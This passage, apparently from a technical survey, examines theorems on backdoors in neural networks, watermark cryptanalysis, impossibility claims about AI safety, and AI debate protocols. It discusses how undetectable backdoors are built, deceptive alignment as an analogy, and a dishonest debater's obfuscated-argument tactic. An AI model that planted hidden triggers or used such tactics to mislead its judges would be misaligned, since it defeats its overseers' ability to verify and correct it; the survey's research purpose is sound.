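The white-box theorem is harder to apply. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has d = 150,528 coordinates. At this size, c = 2 allows the attacker to change 387 coordinates, c = 4 allows 19, and c = 10 allows 3. There are about 6 × 10¹⁴ sets of three coordinates, so an exhaustive search could find a trigger that small, although the theorem guarantees undetectability for c = 10 once d is large enough. The training algorithm also requires a hidden layer of about 280 million units for an error of 0.1 and a failure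 probability of 1%, if the hidden constant is 1. Networks in practical use are much narrower and adjust all their layers during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept.

### Defending against a random trigger

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game about functions with yes-or-no outputs:

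1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which it is.

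The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if a single defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

Defence is possible only because the trigger is random and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who saw x* first could choose f to output 1 only at x*, and f* to output 1 only at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a single random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

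How well the defender can do depends on the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "output 1 above a cutoff" on the number line have VC dimension 1. They can label any one point either way, but they can't give the lower of two points a 1 and the higher a 0. Christiano and colleagues prove that with unlimited computation the best possible confidence is

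max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

where Θ hides constant factors in both directions. As the VC dimension grows, the confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/VC(F).

To see why, suppose the VC dimension is v. The attacker can spread D evenly over v inputs that F can label in every way, and then flip the label of one. The other labels don't reveal the flip, which affects only 1/v of the inputs. When ε is well below 1/v, the defender can draw a sample of inputs, label them with the suspect function, and train a new predictor on them. A small enough sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the predictor has in effect learned from f. The defender repeats this with many samples and reports a backdoor if most predictors disagree with the suspect function on the input in question.

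### The threshold for a large model

If R bits are enough to describe any function in a class, the class contains at most 2ᴿ functions, and its VC dimension is at most R. For one yes-or-no feature of a model's answers, such as whether it agrees to a request, R is 1.6 × 10¹² if the model has 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each. The constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof sketch imply that the defender fails with probability at most about 15·VC(F)·ε. For 99% confidence, ε has to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one input in 2.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, a service that handles a billion prompts a day would meet a trigger by chance about once in 6,600 years.

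The guarantee therefore covers only extremely rare triggers. Ordinary testing can find more common ones. A tester who runs a billion random prompts and can recognise a bad answer has at least a 99% chance of finding any given trigger with a frequency above about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Neither method covers triggers with frequencies between the two limits, which differ by a factor of about ten million.

The defender's strategy is also unusable in practice. Each predictor needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ labelled samples, or 300 per bit of the model, and the training method in the proof takes exponential time.

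The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. R is only an upper limit on the VC dimension, and the matching attack requires a distribution of inputs chosen to suit it, but the prompts people type don't follow such a distribution. A trigger above the threshold may well be detectable in a real model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Defenders with limited computing time

Christiano and colleagues also study defenders limited to polynomial time. They call a class *efficiently defendable* if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), the defender can reach confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Here n, the number of input bits, is the security parameter. Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples is efficiently defendable, because the defender can train the predictors quickly.

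If one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* both exist, then polynomial-size circuits, which neural networks can imitate, are not efficiently defendable. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The proof uses ε = 2⁻ⁿ, so f and f* differ on a single input out of 2ⁿ. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, since 2⁻ⁿ is far below 1/VC(F), but a defender limited to polynomial time can do only negligibly better than guessing.

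The same framework gives a practical defence for decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can follow a suspicious input down the tree and flag it if it ends at an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*, at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs reach the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on all of those inputs. So a + b is at least 60, and at least one of the two leaves has depth 30 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰. A defender who raises the alarm whenever an input reaches depth 30 or more therefore loses less than one game in a million, and needs only to run the tree once. This is a concrete bound at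 a fixed size. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*, because it examines how the model arrives at its answer, and they say examples are scarce.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) introduce methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo some number, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random u and has the program compute (x + u) + (y − u). This takes three calls, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%. The user repeats the calculation with fresh values of u and takes the majority answer, which is almost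 certainly right.

Their definition of security requires the cleaned model to be essentially the same as one from a clean source that is independent of the suspect model. The source is independent because "there is a clean source" comes before "for every suspect model" in the definition. The attacker may choose the input, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game the trigger is random.

In the theorems about linear and polynomial functions, the security parameter s instead sets how many times the defender queries the suspect model. The defender can lower the probability of failure by increasing s, without changing the size of the model.

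In exchange, the defender has to assume that the correct answers follow a simple pattern. If they are close to a linear function of n input variables, the number of queries doesn't depend on n. But to get within δ of the clean value, the suspect model must be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. For n = 150,528 and δ = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. For polynomials of degree k, errors grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ, which is about 7 × 10¹¹ for n = 1,000 and k = 3 if the hidden constant is 1. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the growth in the linear case to roughly n^(9/10) if the noise in the correct labels is harmless.

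The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on random samples, but usually cannot verify the assumption about the task. There is no reason to think that good answers to a language model's prompts are close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, still includes "When is defence against backdoors possible?" in its list of problems.

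### Watermarks as a check on parameters

Watermarks for AI-generated text and images show what can happen when someone puts numbers into a proof of undetectability. A *watermark* is a hidden signal in a model's output that the holder of a secret key can detect. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced a cryptographic tool for making watermarks, the pseudorandom code. Watermarked output should look ordinary to anyone without the key, and the signal should survive limited editing. The proof of undetectability assumes that two problems, learning parity with noise and planted XOR, are hard to solve. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) defines the code's length as a function of the security parameter, so the code can be as long as security requires.

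In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the security of the only practical version at realistic sizes. A security level of b bits means the best known attack takes about 2ᵇ operations, and 128 bits is a common target.

| | Claimed by the asymptotic definition | Measured by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image watermark | Attacker's advantage is negligible | Below 46 bits |
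| Text watermark | Attacker's advantage is negligible | At most 75 bits for code lengths up to 2¹⁷ |

A single processor core running a billion operations a second takes about twenty hours to perform 2⁴⁶ operations. In some settings, an attacker can detect the watermark with 2²² operations, or about four million. To reach 128 bits of security, the text watermark would need a code length above 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Wang and colleagues put the maximum output of leading language models at 2¹⁵ tokens, or about 33,000. When they tried the text watermark on a DeepSeek model, the text was too predictable to carry the signal, and the scheme's own decoder couldn't detect the watermark.

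These measurements don't contradict the asymptotic theorem, which allows the code to be as long as necessary. In practice, the length of the model's output limits how long the code can be. The white-box backdoor theorem has the same weakness, because developers choose the size of a network and its inputs for accuracy and cost. The theorem doesn't give the number of operations needed to detect a backdoor in a network of a given size.

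### What this means for one trained network

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk. This is justified as a warning about the worst case. No seller of a backdoor scanner that works by querying models can promise that it will work on all of them. Certificates of robustness have a similar problem. Suppose a training method guarantees that no small change to an input causes an error. If the method has an undetectable backdoor, an attacker can produce a classifier that fails after a small change to any input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust ones. An auditor therefore needs evidence about who trained the model and how, including how they made the random choices in training.

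The theorems can also be read more narrowly, as statements about networks that someone has specially built. They are about a detector's average success over many networks from the attacker's training procedure, once n is large enough. They do not show that a backdoor in one particular network is hard to detect, since no single yes-or-no question is hard in the theorists' sense. They also give no reason to suspect a backdoor in a network whose developer was not trying to plant one.

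Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is being trained and to behave differently when those signs are missing. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscation used in their proof, though a trained network could plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a developer has the training data and whole training history, which the defender in their game lacks. The positive results don't easily apply to deceptive alignment either, because nothing ensures that a deceptive model's trigger is random.

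Which reading matters therefore depends on the threat. A developer who buys models from a supplier or fears sabotage by an employee should take the worst case seriously, but these theorems are of little use to one who worries about what training produces without tampering. AISI asks whether the hardness results would change if the model were a small circuit that calls heuristic subroutines, since most encryption techniques need large circuits. A finding that backdoors in such models are detectable would be more relevant to untampered networks, provided that training produces models of this form.

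## Impossibility results: all possible programs against one program

The backdoor theorems concern networks deliberately built to be hard to inspect. Other papers claim more broadly that nobody can determine whether an AI system is harmful, that every language model must make things up, or that agreeing on human values takes too much communication. Each claim rests on a theorem about a family of programs or problems, and such a theorem may imply nothing about any particular model.

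### Deciding harm for every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the run will end. Suppose that a program called Harm could always determine whether running program R on input D harms humans. It would then solve the halting problem:

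1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and, if that run ends, does something harmful.
3. Ask Harm whether HaltHarm is harmful on the input (T, I). The answer is yes exactly when T halts on I.

Since no program solves the halting problem, the checker Harm can't exist. The theorem applies even to checkers with unlimited running time and memory, but it rules out only those that are correct in every case. Every proposed checker answers wrongly or never answers in at least one case.

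The theorem does not apply to a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know". Such a checker can certify a program if it finds a proof of safety and reject it otherwise. It will reject some harmless programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

Whether one program does harm on one input is a single yes-or-no question, and no such question is undecidable. Undecidability can still concern a single program if its input varies. HaltHarm is one fixed program, but no procedure can sort all of its infinitely many inputs into harmful and harmless ones. A developer doesn't need to sort them, because HaltHarm does harm whenever T halts, so nobody should release it. A developer wants a program that does no harm on any input. The proof itself depends on such programs, because step 2 assumes that T can't hurt anyone while it runs in isolation. T can be any of infinitely many programs, some of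 them extremely complicated, and Alfonseca and colleagues treat all of them as harmless.

A time limit also removes the undecidability. To find out whether HaltHarm does harm within a trillion steps, one can run T in isolation for a trillion steps. Language models have such limits, since each token takes a bounded amount of computation and developers cap the number of tokens. If harm depends only on the output text, the question is decidable in principle by checking every prompt. But with 100,000 possible tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, far too many to check.

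Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling, but argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligent machine useless, because it would have to run arbitrary programs and take the state of the world as its input. The theorem doesn't support this prediction about engineering, since programmers routinely write simple, checkable programs in fully general languages.

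The paper also compares containment with the "busy beaver" problem, which asks whether a simple machine with a given number of internal states will have written more than a certain number of symbols when it halts. The general problem is undecidable, and in 2016 about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024. Undecidability in general did not prevent people from deciding every five-state machine, but their success does not guarantee that the six-state case can be settled. One known six-state machine writes more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols before it halts.

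### Language models that must be wrong somewhere

*Hallucination* usually means a fluent but false statement by a language model. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines it as any mismatch between the model's output and the answer given by a function f, which assigns one correct answer to every question. The questions are all finite strings of tokens, s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Training takes the model through states h₀, h₁, h₂, …, one for each number of examples seen.

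The proof constructs f so that every state of the model is wrong about at least one string. It sets f(s₀) to anything other than h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) to anything other than h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on. A second version makes f(sᵢ) differ from all the answers that h₀ through hᵢ give to sᵢ, so hₖ is wrong about every string from sₖ onwards.

The argument needs infinitely many questions to make the model wrong in every training state. If only a million questions were possible, a model could eventually memorise all the answers. For one frozen model, the proof needs just one question, but the conclusion is then trivial. Someone can define the correct answer to differ from the model's output, just as they could write an answer key that marks any finished exam paper wrong.

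The order of the quantifiers matters even more. For every model there is a truth f that the model gets wrong, but f may depend on the model, whereas a fact such as the capital of France does not. If we fix a computable f before choosing the model, some program computes f perfectly. Training may fail to find that program, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that failure.

Xu and colleagues anticipate the objection that one wrong answer is negligible, and reply with a version of their result in which the model makes infinitely many errors. They also list ordinary tasks that any sufficiently fast model will fail, such as listing all 2ᵐ strings of length m in the letters a and b. They concede that their main theorem does not apply to models with search engines or databases, because these provide information about f beyond the training examples. They also concede that a model can avoid hallucinating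 by never answering.

In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4 listed the strings of length m correctly up to m = 6 and failed at m = 7. Xu and colleagues call this consistent with their theory, but exponential growth can't explain the failure, because the full answer at m = 7 has 896 letters, far fewer than the models could output. A limit on output does guarantee failure at larger sizes. For example, a model that can output at most 128,000 characters can't list the strings of length 14, which contain 229,376 letters in total.

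Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but argue in reply that *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. An example shows how errors can be both inevitable and negligible. Suppose users type s₀ with probability 1/2, s₁ with probability 1/4, s₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. State h₃₀ could be right about the first thirty strings and wrong about all the others. It would err on infinitely many questions, but users would see an error only about once in a billion questions. Xu and colleagues list the lack of a probabilistic treatment among their limitations, yet they conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids. Supporting that conclusion would require knowing how often errors occur in the task at hand.

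*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) bases its claim of inevitability on the assumption, roughly, that situations unlike the training data keep arising. This concern is more relevant to a deployed model, but how often such situations lead to errors has to be measured.

### The price of agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyzes how much communication alignment requires. Its model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective has up to D possible states of the world and a function that gives each state a score between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different beliefs about the state and update them as they exchange messages. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability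 above 1 − δ.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, every method of communication needs at least

Ω(M · N² · log(1/ε)) bits.

Ω is the counterpart of big-O for lower bounds. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an early version of the paper, defines it with two positive constants but gives no values for them. The order of quantifiers is stronger than in the halting and hallucination proofs, because every method fails on the same hard case.

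A larger bound holds for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first reconcile their initial beliefs in a particular way and each bit of a message changes likelihoods by at most a factor β:

Ω(M · N² · (D·ν + log(1/ε))) bits.

Here ν measures how far apart the initial beliefs are, and Nayebi gives the constant as 1/log β. The following values assume ν = 1, β = 2, base-2 logarithms, and a constant of 1 in the general bound.

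| Objectives M | Agents N | States D | Tolerance ε | Any method | Narrower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 133 bits | 20,000 bits |
| 5 | 2 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 598 bits | 21,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 6.6 × 10⁹ bits | 10¹² bits |
| 5 | 2 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.01 | 133 bits | 2.5 × 10³¹ bits |

The tolerance hardly matters, since making it ten million times stricter multiplies the general bound by only 4.5, and δ appears in neither formula. The general bound depends mainly on the number of agents, which is squared in the formula. The narrower bound depends mainly on the number of states, and a hundred yes-or-no features are enough to describe 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

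Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and recommends agreeing on a short list. The general bound supports this only weakly. It is 17 bytes at the modest values, and about 830 megabytes for a thousand agents with a thousand objectives. The bound grows exponentially only if the number of objectives or agents does, for instance if there are about as many objectives as states.

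The dependence on D comes from having to reconcile beliefs about every state. Nayebi cites a theorem by Scott Aaronson that two agents who start from the same beliefs can agree in O(1/(δε²)) messages, however many states there are. With ε = δ = 0.1 and a constant of 1, that is 1,000 messages.

Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, using

O(M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages,

and describes the upper and lower bounds for the narrower class as matching up to an additive polynomial term. For 5 objectives, 10 agents, 1,000 states and ε = δ = 0.1, the first term is 500,000. The additive term is 1.25 × 10¹³, or 25 million times as large.

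Nayebi calculates that two agents with limited computing power, one objective, shared initial beliefs and very loose tolerances would need around 10^(10¹³) basic operations. But this number is an upper bound on the time one method takes, and faster methods may exist. Nayebi also proves an exponential lower bound for agents that learn about each other by sampling. With D states, they may need about eᴰ samples, but only when their initial beliefs differ by about e⁻ᴰ. For 100 states, that means 10⁴³ samples to detect a difference of 10⁻⁴³, which most developers could safely ignore.

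Nayebi defends the model as a best case, arguing that if perfectly rational agents with noiseless messages need a lot of communication to agree, real ones will do no better. The agents are idealized, but the lower bounds are for worst-case objectives and initial beliefs. They apply to an actual AI system and its users only if their objectives and beliefs resemble the hard cases in the proofs.

### Worst-case hardness and one model

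Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of a powerful AI system is computationally intractable. The main theorem is that it is *coNP-complete* to check whether a policy (a rule that maps inputs to outputs) is safe on every input. In coNP problems, a "no" answer has a short proof, which here is one input that leads to harm. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and most theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them. Yao's proof turns any logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. A fast verifier for all policies could therefore be used to check quickly whether any formula is always true.

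The family includes policies that are easy to verify as well as hard ones. A program that refuses every request is safe on every input, and anyone can check this by reading one line of code. The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to verify a particular trained model.

Yao defends the worst-case approach by arguing that a capable system will search for edge cases, making every deployment a worst case. This is a good reason to require that a given policy be safe on every input. But coNP-completeness concerns the policy in the family that is hardest to verify, and a simple policy does not become harder to verify when an adversary chooses its inputs.

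Yao also claims that the hardness persists when a small error rate ε is acceptable. The theorem requires ε to be below the smallest possible nonzero error rate, so it still permits no errors. Elsewhere, Yao puts the threshold at about 2^(−Ω(m)), where m measures the system's expressiveness, and says that a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. That is backwards, because the hardness applies below the threshold, and the threshold shrinks as m grows. If m counts input bits and the hidden constant is 1, then 10⁻⁹ is below the threshold only for m up to 29, which is small enough for a computer to test every input (at most 537 million). For larger systems, 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would establish an error rate below 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, provided the tester can recognise failures and the test inputs resemble those in actual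 use.

Yao also argues that safe policies are rare. There are 2^(2ᵐ) yes-or-no functions of m bits, so if exactly one of them is safe, its share is 1 in 65,536 at m = 4 and 1 in 2^1024 at m = 10. The function that determines whether a number is even is just as rare, yet programmers can easily write it. Yao states that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that a random choice of weights would never produce one, but in Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold of 0.01.

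Physicists have encountered the same gap between the difficulty of a family of problems and the difficulty of one instance. *Fast optimization algorithms and the cosmological constant* (2017) asks whether the measured value of the cosmological constant solves a problem too hard for the universe to have computed. The computation required for brute-force search suggested that it might. In the model the paper examines, better algorithms reduce the required computation to well within the capacity of the observable universe.

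Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply worst-case hardness to predicting a model's mistakes. They consider undecidability results difficult to apply to real models and use *Littlestone's dimension* instead. Suppose a learner sees items one at a time, guesses yes or no for each, and then sees the correct answer, which follows some rule from a known class. Littlestone's dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best possible learner to make by choosing the items. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree, with an item at each branching point, in which every path of yes and no answers fits some rule in the class. For the eight possible cutoffs on seven points, it is 3, because the adversary can force three mistakes by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range.

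In Spelda and Stritecky's setting, the items are tokens and each rule is a safe response. Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved that, under a standard hardness assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension of every class to within a constant factor, even given the whole class as a table. Spelda and Stritecky infer from this that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a model will make when it receives a restricted request. They add that this may help safety, since attackers face the same difficulty.

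Neither conclusion follows for a particular model. A tree of depth d needs 2ᵈ different rules at its leaves, so the dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. For a million safe responses, it is at most 19. This limit may be far from the true value, but it is easy to calculate. The dimension also describes the best learner facing the worst sequence, while a developer can find out how often an actual model errs by running it and counting the errors. Attackers don't need to know the dimension to find a prompt that works, and Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite a method that searches for such prompts automatically.

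### A lower bound at 610 symbols

Hardness results can apply at a fixed size. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved one in 1974 and published it in a journal in 2002 as *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*. The problem is to decide whether sentences about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers are true. The sentences are written in the weak monadic second-order theory of one successor, or WS1S. The alphabet has 63 symbols, so six bits encode each symbol and a sentence of 610 symbols takes 3,660 bits. Any circuit that correctly decides all sentences of this length contains more than 10¹²⁵ gates, which is more than the number of protons that could be packed into the known universe.

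Stockmeyer and Meyer had to count gates instead of running time, because a machine with a stored table of answers is fast at any fixed input size. They also needed an extraordinarily hard problem, and Meyer had already shown that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide WS1S. They added decimal numbers and symbols such as ≤ to the language to keep sentences short, and tracked the constants through the whole proof. At the end of 1973, researchers knew exponential lower bounds for several problems, but nobody had carefully worked out the input size at which any of these bounds takes effect.

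The proof resembles the paradox of "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words". Claude Shannon showed by counting that some functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates. A short sentence can single out one such function and state its value on a given input. A circuit that decides all the sentences can therefore compute this function, so it needs at least as many gates. By Shannon's estimate, 10¹²⁵ gates correspond to functions of about 424 bits, which makes it plausible that 610 symbols are enough.

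The result extends the claim that hallucination is inevitable to every actual model. A machine that had performed 10²⁰ gate operations per second since the Big Bang would have performed fewer than 10³⁸. So any language model that answers "true" or "false" to every WS1S sentence of 610 symbols is wrong about at least one of them. Random guessing doesn't help much, because at 614 symbols the same bound applies to circuits that are right with probability at least 2/3 on each sentence. Whether a WS1S sentence is true does not depend on the model, unlike Xu and colleagues' f. But the theorem doesn't identify a sentence that a given model gets wrong, or show that such sentences are common.

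Without explicit constants, even a fast-growing lower bound can rule out almost nothing at this size. Xu and colleagues' list includes deciding statements in Presburger arithmetic, a simpler logic of whole numbers. This requires at least on the order of 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some unspecified c above zero. At n = 610, that is about 4 × 10²⁰ steps if c is 0.01, but only 3 steps if c is 0.001.

Nobody can yet prove a lower bound for safety verification like the one Stockmeyer and Meyer proved for WS1S. Their method works because WS1S sentences can describe exponentially long computations, which NP-complete problems apparently can't. In 2002, the best lower bounds for unrestricted circuits on any problem in NP were at most about 3n gates. The same held for coNP, since a circuit can reverse its answer with almost no extra gates. For an input of 3,660 bits, that is about 11,000 gates.

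## AI debate: how much computation the theorems demand

Complexity theory can also guide the design of methods for supervising AI systems, such as the one proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems argue about a question, a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The judge may know far less than either debater. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both systems learn to argue for true answers.

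*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes such a debate. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the deployed program uses a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

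Theorems about debate show that certain rules lead to correct verdicts on a whole family of problems. The variable that grows is n, the length of the question in bits. The theorems differ mainly in how much computation they assume the debaters have.

### Perfect debaters

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly these problems by watching a debate between perfect players. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) writes this result as DEBATE = PSPACE. If the same judge read a single written argument instead, it could decide only problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs.

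Board games show why the second player helps. Suppose a judge knows the rules of chess but can't tell who is winning in some position. If two perfect players finish the game, the judge learns the answer from the result. With 10 possible moves at each turn and 20 turns left, there are 10²⁰ possible continuations, but the judge needs to watch only one, because a perfect player would have chosen a better move if there had been one.

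The players have to do the computation that the judge avoids, and every known method for solving the hardest PSPACE problems takes exponential time. If the players are strong but not optimal, the outcome of the debate shows only who played better. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) therefore calls the comparison between AI debates and PSPACE a promising analogy.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little of a debate. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer. The first debater writes down the output of every gate, and the second points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the position of that gate, its output and its two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 43 bits for a trillion gates. The second debater only needs to evaluate the circuit.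 For PSPACE problems in general, the judge needs only O(log n) bits, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) limits how much computation the honest debater needs. The 2018 framework assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. In the new protocols, a polynomial number of steps is enough, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. The number of human judgements stays constant as the problem grows. The 2023 preprint gives the example of an AI system that drafts contracts, where a person would check a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract is. The theorems also allow for human judgements that vary at random.

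In exchange, the debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. A system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This is reasonable for a calculation, but some arguments are too long to write out.

In recursive debate, the debaters expand only the part of the argument in dispute. One debater divides a claim into q subclaims, and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this d times, until a person can judge the remaining subclaim. With q = 10 and d = 10, the full argument has ten billion end points, but a single debate reaches only one.

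### Flaws that neither debater can find

In a recursive debate, the honest debater has to know which subclaim to challenge. In an *obfuscated argument*, the dishonest debater exploits this by dividing an easy question into hard subclaims, one of which is false, but neither debater can work out which one.

The standard example uses a number x that is the product of two random 1,024-bit primes. The dishonest debater does almost no work. It claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly prove x composite with the Miller–Rabin primality test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To pick an interval that contains a factor, the opponent would have to factor x, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that. If the opponent guesses an interval at each level instead, it has less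 than one chance in 10⁶¹⁶ of ending at a factor.

Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it emerged naturally in her experiments, and infer that training may also tend towards obfuscated arguments in some settings. The debaters in her experiments were people, so the results show that the tactic is easy to discover, but not how often AI debaters would use it.

### The prover-estimator protocol

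In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy, the first debater, the *prover*, presents the argument. The second, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers the question. The estimator gives a probability p that the correct answer is yes. A random draw turns p into a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
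2. The prover states whether p is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into q subquestions.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of answers to the subquestions.
4. A random draw selects one combination. A rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote, turns it into a yes (1) or a no (0) for the main question. If the prover called p too low, it earns this result minus p, multiplied by the stake for the round. If it called p too high, it earns p minus the result. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
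5. The prover picks a subquestion. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After d rounds, a person answers the remaining question, and this answer takes the place of the random draw.

Step 4 penalizes inconsistent probability estimates. If the estimator gives the main question a probability of 0.9 but its probabilities for the subquestions imply 0.5, a prover that called 0.9 too high gains 0.4 times the stake on average.

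The estimator can now answer the false claim about x without factoring x. Exactly one of the ten intervals contains the smallest factor, so the estimator gives each interval a probability of 10%. The prover has to choose an interval and say whether its estimate is too high or too low, but it doesn't know which interval contains the factor. If it picks an interval at random and says 10% is too high, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero.

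### Stability

An estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover who divides the argument for a real prime into intervals. The protocol can't distinguish the two arguments, so it rejects both. An honest prover is sure to win only with a *stable* argument, meaning one where small errors about the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion.

The 2025 version of the paper defined *(ε, ρ)-stability* to mean that if each of the estimator's probabilities changes by less than ε, the probability of a yes to the main question changes by less than ρε. These were conditional probabilities, each for an answer given the answers before it. Three researchers later found that this definition made the main theorem wrong. They co-authored the corrected version of July 2026, in which the definition uses the overall probability of each answer and the bound must hold with the same ρ for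 every error size ε.

A majority vote shows the difference. Suppose two thirds of many subclaims are true, so that a quarter of the true ones would have to be false to reverse the majority. The estimator can put a 4% probability on a random quarter of the true subclaims all being false. Its estimate for each true subclaim is then off by only one percentage point, but its estimate for the conclusion is off by four, so ρ is 4. The old definition didn't count this as a small change, because once a few subclaims have turned out false, the probability that the next one is false jumps far above 1%.

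If the conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q, because the estimator can spread its doubt across the subclaims so that exactly one is false. The argument from intervals has this form.

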